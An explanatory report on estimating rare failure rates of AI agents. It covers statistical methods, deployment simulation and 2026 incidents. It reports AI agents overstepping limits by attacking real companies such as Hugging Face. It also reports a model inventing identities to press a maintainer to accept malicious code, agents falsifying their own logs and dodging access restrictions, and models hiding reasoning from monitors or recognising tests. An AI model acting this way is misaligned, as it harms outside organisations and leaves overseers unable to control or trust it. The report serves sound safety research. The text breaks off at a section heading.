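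OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's automated tests, indirect prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, about an eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

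OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The test gives agents a difficult or impossible task and an opportunity to exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, although a test without failures cannot show that the true rate is zero.

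Astra's behaviour has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when the testers told it to. According to the news site Transformer, Astra also mentioned being tested much more often, which led Apollo to question how much its own tests could show. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can establish.

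Newer versions don't always improve either, as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra showed. The 2026 results support the anti-scheming study's main finding that training can make a known kind of misbehaviour much rarer, but they don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models never suspected a test.

### Training models to fail predictably

If some failures will remain, developers could try to make them easier to forecast. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompts will be by extending a line through the highest risks in a smaller test. Schwarzer and Niekum found that this method can badly underestimate the danger. They tested 11 models on real users' toxic prompts, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low.

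To solve this, they changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small group representing a test and a large group representing deployment. They used the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. Some adjustments could make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous, so their main method blocks those that would directly raise a prompt's risk. Without this protection, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a harmful answer rose from about 11% to over 50%.

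In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training method reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. Training the model only to reduce its risk made it about equally safe but reduced the error less than sixfold. In another experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on rare traps. The new method reduced the error 14-fold, no better than ordinary training to improve the agent's performance.

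A gentler version of the method cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third while barely changing the model. Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have, and most of the tasks were artificial. They also tested only new examples of the kinds of task they had trained on, so the forecasts might still fail on a completely new kind of danger.

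Before a company gives an agent access to anything valuable, a better forecast could show that the agent's worst failures will be too likely at the planned scale. The company still wouldn't know which run will fail, so it couldn't send the risky requests to a person as it could in the date-format example.

### The case for optimism

Optimists can point out that the thirtyfold reduction came from an early method, and that training on one narrow kind of covert action reduced many others. Two more reductions of the same size would bring the rate in those tests from 0.4% to about one in 225,000. Millions of runs in actual use will also expose failures that no tester thought of, and developers can turn each one into new training tasks, which helps protect every customer who uses the updated model.

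Later reductions are likely to be harder. When o3 acted covertly in 13% of test runs, researchers could find about one example in every eight runs. At 0.4%, they would need about 250 runs to find one, and the remaining failures might have less in common. Hobbhahn also worries about models that already recognise tests before anti-scheming training begins. Such a model might detect that it is in training, give the answer it predicts the developer wants and be rewarded for it. Training would then reinforce this behaviour, and the measured failure rate would fall whether or not the model had become less inclined to scheme.

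Repeated training is probably enough for low-stakes work. If mistakes do little harm and the company notices them, training can keep losses small even when new failures continue to appear. But in high-stakes work, someone has to suffer the first disaster before the developer can learn from it.

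## Measuring failures too rare for ordinary tests

If a single failure could be disastrous, a company needs to estimate its agent's failure rate before giving the agent access to anything valuable. The simplest way is to run the agent many times and count the failures. This works well for a failure that happens once in 100 runs. For much rarer failures, the company needs an impractical number of runs, and mistakes in grading the runs can outnumber the failures. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low rates from smaller tests.

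### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent test runs without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take the rate that would make this chance exactly 5% as a 95% upper bound on p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound works out at:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the claim that an agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. For a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million. If each run takes an hour, 3 million runs would take 342 years one after another, or about four months with 1,000 copies of the agent working at once.

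If the agent fails once during the test, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 runs to support a bound of one in 1,000. If the company then fixes the agent, it can't count the earlier clean runs, because they tested a different agent.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out that a test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. One of their examples is a 2,800-run evaluation from the anti-scheming study, which found no misgrading by the retrained o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930.

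The rule also assumes that the test runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. A company that tests it on 30 tasks, 100 times each, has a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs. It might then conclude that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, when the true rate is one in 100. Running 3,000 different tasks once each would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

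Repeating prompts still helps identify which ones are dangerous. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) sampled five answers to each of 5,694 prompts, then ran a separate test with 150 answers each. For the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both tests, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But 16% of the prompts that produced no failures in the short test produced at least one in the long test. Five safe answers to a prompt rule out only failure rates above about 45%.

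Testers with a limited budget can choose which prompts to repeat. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail, based on their wording and meaning. By testing the tenth it ranked riskiest more thoroughly, they found about a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Nobody can read 3 million runs, so testers usually rely on a grader, often another language model, to flag failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the grader wrongly flags one good run in 10,000. A million runs will produce about ten real failures and 100 false alarms. If the grader catches every real failure, it will flag about 110 runs, so the measured failure rate will be about 11 times the true one.

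If the grader catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good runs, then:

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

A company could try to subtract the false alarms, but it would need to know the false alarm rate, f, very precisely. Suppose it believes that f is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 0.8 in 10,000. The grader will flag about 90 runs in the million, the company will subtract 100, and its estimate of the failure rate will be negative.

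Having people check the flagged runs is better. Reading 110 runs is practical and removes the false alarms, but it doesn't recover failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound from a clean test doubles to 6/n, so the company needs 6,000 clean runs to support a bound of one in 1,000. Testers can plant known failures among the runs to see how many the grader catches, but real failures may be harder to spot.

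Broadwater and Broadwater checked their grader against 200 answers that one of them had scored without seeing its verdicts. The grader agreed with the human on 80% of the answers and caught 76% of the failures the human had identified. A check of this size can reveal a poor grader but can't show that one is good enough for rare failures. Even if a grader made no mistakes on 200 harmless answers, that would show only, by the rule of three, that it wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless answers. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000, people would have to read about 30,000 harmless answers.

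### OpenAI's deployment simulation

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method for doing this in June. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with a model already in use, after removing identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
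2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Graders count the known kinds. The share of replies showing each kind becomes the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

They applied the method to ChatGPT models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about what a tool had returned. For the earlier models, they made the forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They later revised these when they improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates.

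The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's standard tests for disallowed content, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the standard tests did so in seven (54%). Three of the standard tests' six errors concerned extremist content, which none of the models had produced in those tests. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16 times.

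The second method assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company can't know before release which categories those will be, though a large change in a forecast would be a reason to investigate.

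The median error across forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs in ten of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

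To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulation sampled replies, which they say they have since corrected.

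All these comparisons are based on what the graders flagged. If a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both wrong.

The researchers also found, in hindsight, that the audit step would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. This behaviour was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer ones. For GPT-5.4, they assumed that an audit of about 700,000 real conversations would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more often than about once in 35,000.

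OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. That is plausible, since each of the three earlier models contributed about 200,000 conversations. A sample that size has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a one-in-200,000 behaviour, and an 82% chance of containing none of a one-in-a-million behaviour. Measuring behaviours ten times rarer would take ten times as many conversations.

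Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests.

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's data to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

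### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what their tools return. An unreleased agent running commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to generate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

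The simulator was much more realistic when it had more information. The researchers gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The original run helped it reproduce events such as a service going down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The researchers then showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

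When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 in this way, it misbehaved at rates close to those seen when staff used it for real work. They also used the simulation to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release. The evidence so far shows that the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of an agent already in use, which is easier than predicting how a new one will behave.

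### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing on the other prompts. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, and extrapolate from the highest values to a larger deployment. They first convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. One in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 1,000 has −1.93 and one in two has 0.37. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If they do, the score of the riskiest prompt rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, n:

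score of the riskiest prompt ≈ c + d × log n

Jones and colleagues find c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth riskiest, which represents the worst prompt we would expect among 100, has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. The riskiest has a probability of 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic short, we can draw the line through these two points:

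| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest prompt | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (test) | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (test) | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.29 to the score, which multiplies −log p by three quarters. The company should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to cause a failure about 2.1% of the time, 21 times as often as the riskiest prompt in its test.

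Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

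The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. All the forecasts in Schwarzer and Niekum's test, described in the previous section, were too low.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of prompt is as common in the test as in deployment. It also assumes that the test is large enough to show how the highest risks are distributed. In the earlier example with the unusual date format, a test of 1,000 requests would probably contain only ordinary ones, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure. All the scores would be the same, so the fitted line would be flat, and the method would forecast a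 one-in-a-million chance of failure for the riskiest request when the true chance is one in two.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated that the open model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4. The riskiest version, which asked how to spread such beliefs most potently, had a 19% chance of producing a harmful answer. A company that tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk from ordinary users.

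Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.01% by counting also requires generating tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other sentences.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling offers a cheaper way to estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. Researchers alter the model so that it fails more often, sample answers from the altered version, then correct for the alteration. To do this, they give each failure a weight:

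weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures divided by the total number of samples, including those without a failure.

Suppose we ask an agent to clear out old test data, and it can delete the live database by mistake with either of two commands. The original model issues command A once in 100,000 runs and command B twice in 100,000, though we don't yet know how often it fails overall. We alter the model so that it issues A in 15% of runs and B in 5%, then run it 1,000 times:

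| Command | Failures seen | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.00001 / 0.15 = 0.000067 | 0.01 |
| B | 50 | 0.00002 / 0.05 = 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The total weight is 0.03. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of three in 100,000, which is correct. Running the original model 1,000 times would have given us only a 3% chance of seeing any failure.

The estimate is reliable only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the original model also issues a command C in four runs out of 100,000, and the altered model issues it in ten out of 100,000. The true failure rate is now seven in 100,000. In 1,000 runs of the altered model, there is a 90% chance that C never appears, in which case the estimate stays at about three in 100,000. If C appears once, its weight of 0.4 raises the estimate to 43 in 100,000, about six times the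 true rate. The method is correct on average, but any one estimate can be badly wrong.

Longer outputs make this problem worse because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the altered model gives each word in a 1,000-word answer a probability only 1% higher than the original model does, the altered model is about 21,000 times as likely to produce the whole answer.

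### Four methods from 2026

Four methods published in 2026 estimate very low failure rates with far fewer samples than direct counting requires. The first two use importance sampling, the third combines it with extrapolation, and the fourth treats the model as a black box.

| Method | Access needed | Samples or computing needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Single answers from five open models |
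| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights, which the method retrains | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest events | Text from two small models |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Next-word probabilities before and after safety training | About 1,000 graded answers for each measurement | Short pieces of code from one model |
| Eshra and colleagues | Only the ability to send prompts and read answers | As few as 200 evaluations | Single answers from 12 models |

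Angell and colleagues showed why repeated sampling matters. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model trained to refuse them. The share of requests that succeeded was 1.6% when they took only the model's most likely answer, and 74% succeeded at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. To reduce the number of samples needed, they compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then shifted it towards the unsafe pattern. They mixed this unsafe version with the original to keep the weights from becoming too uneven.

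Most of the estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, but direct counts are less reliable for the rarest failures. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 answers, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples will include no failures.

Yang and colleagues alter the model by retraining it, a method they call iterative unalignment. The earlier method needs examples of the failure to decide how to alter the model, but these may be almost impossible to obtain when the failure is very rare. Iterative unalignment instead uses a separate signal of whether the model is getting closer to the failure, and it checks during training that the weights remain stable.

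The researchers chose more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of their estimates on the small model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples per estimate after training. These estimates are rough, but counting how often the events occurred in 128 samples would almost always have found nothing. The models tested had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones.

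Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, reverses the change that safety training made to a model's next-word probabilities, then continues in the same direction until failures become common. In their main example, a model had to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. After 5.5 steps away from the safety-trained version, the model wrote unsafe code in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

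ALE then works out how quickly the failure rate would fall on the way back. It needs only one batch of samples for this, because the word probabilities of each failing answer show how strongly that answer responds to the change. If each step back cut the failure rate to a fifth, for example, the rate for the safety-trained version would be:

(124 / 1,024) / 5^5.5 ≈ one in 58,000

When checked against direct counts, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rate. ALE also calculates an ordinary importance-sampling estimate from the same answers. On one programming task, none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Importance sampling gave a rate about 77 times too low, while ALE's extrapolation was about 1.3 times too high. But extrapolation was about eight times too low on another task and five times too high on a third.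 Importance sampling was usually more accurate when the altered model produced nearly all of the original's failures.

ALE reduces grading more than it reduces computing. For the short pieces of code, it needed about 14,300 graded answers in total, compared with 56,100 for an importance-sampling method that used graded answers to choose the altered model. ALE also generated about 36,000 ungraded answers to decide where to measure, which is worthwhile if grading requires people or slow tests.

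Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach rare events in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer longer than 1,000 words. The method keeps those prompts and varies them, retaining only variants that still produce more than 1,000 words. If one in ten of these produces more than 3,000 words, and one in ten of those more than 10,000, then the chance of an answer longer than 10,000 words is:

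1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = one in 1,000

They used this method to estimate how often models write excessively long or repetitive answers, and they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the models' internals. But they constructed the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate rates in real use. The method also needs a behaviour that varies by degree. It would be harder to apply to an agent that deletes a database, because there may be no visible difference between a run that nearly ended in deletion and one that never came close.

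### Applying these methods to agents

None of the four methods has a published test on agents that use tools over many steps. Jones and colleagues came a little closer by asking a model multiple-choice questions about actions, such as whether to resist being shut down, but they acknowledge that its answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations. Of the methods described here, only deployment simulation has been tried on real agent runs.

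Importance sampling could in principle work for agents. Tools respond the same way to an action whichever version of the model takes it, so their responses would cancel out of the weights. But a run may contain many thousands of words, and the differences between the two versions would compound across all of them. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to longer conversations by simulating the user, but have not yet tested this.

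A company that rents a model usually can't alter it or see all its word probabilities, so it depends on the developer to apply the first three methods. It can still test the agent on a sample of past tasks, with simulated tools, and include a larger share of risky tasks than the agent normally gets. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as a way to measure rarer failures, provided that the testers correct for the extra risky tasks.

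Suppose 1% of the requests a company's agent handles involve live customer data. The company tests the agent on 5,000 of these requests and 5,000 ordinary ones. The agent fails on ten of the customer-data requests and none of the ordinary ones. The failure rate is 0.2% on customer-data requests, which make up 1% of the work, so the estimated overall rate is one in 50,000. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have included only about 100 involving customer data, and would probably have shown no failures.

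The company still can't claim that its agent fails only once in 50,000 runs. By the rule of three, 5,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% on ordinary requests, which make up 99% of the work. The overall rate could therefore be as high as about one in 1,600. To support a lower figure, the company would have to test many more ordinary requests, or show that the agent lacks the access to do serious harm while handling them.

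## Failure rates reported from real use and large-scale testing

Developers and testing bodies have reported rates of agent misbehaviour, some from daily work and some from large tests, that range from one run in tens of thousands to more than nine agents in ten. Much of the difference comes from which runs the investigators counted and how strongly the circumstances encouraged misbehaviour.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

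Anthropic learned of the six runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations only because it searched 141,006 security tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It ran the search after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed an intrusion.

The resulting rate of about one in 23,500 understates the risk in the environments where the break-ins happened. All six runs used tests that came from one outside company, Irregular, and accidentally had internet access. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of runs with this fault. If there were 5,000, the rate among them was about one in 830, and if there were 500, it was about one in 83.

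The six runs were not independent either. Four came from a single exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. In each of the four, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Six independent failures would be statistically consistent with a true rate between one in 64,000 and one in 11,000. Counting the four runs as one event leaves three events and widens the range to between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000. Even this wider range is too narrow, because all three incidents depended on the same set-up error.

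The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four runs but carried on, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, but took the machines' 2026 date as evidence that it was in a simulation. Only the newest, an internal research model, stopped, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one company's application. Anthropic tentatively suggested that more advanced models might respond better, but its later reruns of the internal model give little support for this.

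Anthropic had reasons for originally viewing this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it has since withdrawn that view. It had set no limits on where the models could look for the secret, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear proof of a real one. The models also did not deliberately try to escape. These facts explain how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real.

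The operational part of the explanation still matters, because closing the connection would have prevented all six break-ins regardless of the models' reasoning. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a similar case from May 2026, in which a badly configured test environment let one of Google's Gemini models break into three real companies.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

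OpenAI has published figures from its staff's ordinary work with coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A monitor reads the full record of each session, including the agents' reasoning, and covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

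The 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000 runs if the monitor covered 20 million runs, or one in 90,000 if it covered 90 million. But many of the alerts came from staff who were trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate of alerts in ordinary work was lower. An alert is also only a suspicion until someone investigates it.

The absence of any alert at the highest level is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, 20 million runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about one in 6.7 million on the failure rate, if the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only one in ten, the bound rises to about one in 670,000. If a model can always hide a certain kind of scheme from the monitor, the lack of alerts is no evidence against that kind of scheme.

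OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real work. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. Even if they had reported 30 cases, flagging all of them would be consistent with missing up to 10% of similar cases, and would be weak evidence about better-hidden ones. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said this test was easier in several respects than real use.

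Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That could still be nearly 20,000 out of 20 million runs, and unusual set-ups are more likely to lack the normal safeguards.

The alerts were useful even though they don't give a reliable rate. In one case, an agent denied access tried several ways around the restriction, disguising what it was doing, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. Changing the wording made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

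### The attack on Hugging Face

Four months after OpenAI published these figures, its agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a security test. The figures came from monitoring staff's coding work, so they could not be used to predict how the agents would behave in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

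OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 used the main message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat. On 11 July, hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

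The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count:

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|
| All those launched | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Those that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The lowest figure is the most relevant to a developer planning another test of the same kind. The highest is closer to the rate for agents that have an impossible task and find other agents already breaking the rules. Neither figure applies to agents in general, because the agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running without its usual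 security filters.

Participation on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and others spread the news, so the 700 agents did not each decide independently to attack Hugging Face. A statistician could reasonably count this extreme case of correlated failure as one event.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small experiments, but they show that logs can be inaccurate,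 and every failure rate calculated from logs depends on their accuracy.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten of them, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, directed at real people and organisations. The rate was 8% overall but varied by model:

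| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

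These rates come from permissive conditions. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' security filters and gave no instruction against deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

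The sample is also small. Even if the runs were independent, Mythos 5's nine failures in 43 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 11% to 35%, and the five other models' zero failures in 44 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 6.6%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. A single agent took most of the 19 unauthorised actions in one sustained effort.

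AISI noticed the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Nobody was watching the exercise itself for misconduct. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have recorded 122 runs without an incident.

### Incidents gathered from social media

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, looked for misbehaviour in ordinary use instead. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained screenshots of AI systems or links to conversations with them. They used language models to narrow the results:

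| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts matching the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A 5 means that misalignment or concealment is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source open to doubt. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to a popular software library and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post attacking him.

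The study can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs the people posting on X had made. Dividing 698 by the 3.4 million posts gives about one in 4,900, but that figure mostly reflects the choice of search terms. Many failures never reach X, since companies keep their records confidential and users may not recognise a failure. The failures that people do post are likely to be the more dramatic ones, and some may be exaggerated or fake.

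Grading errors could also account for a large part of the total. If the scoring model wrongly gave a qualifying score to one in 500 of the 183,420 posts it read, about 370 of the 895 reports, or two fifths, would be false. The researchers checked its scores on 52 posts and found that it agreed with a human consensus slightly better than two experts agreed with each other. This suggests its scores are generally reliable, but 52 posts are too few to rule out an error rate of one in 500.

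The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But several new agents came out during those months. If people made five times as many runs at the end as at the beginning, the failure rate per run may not have changed. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate these explanations.

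Other catalogues contain far fewer cases because they use different rules. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 cases since 2022. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the company Manifold Security's list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days, so the latest months in any such list will look safer than they were.

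### Disclosures and a survey from autumn 2026

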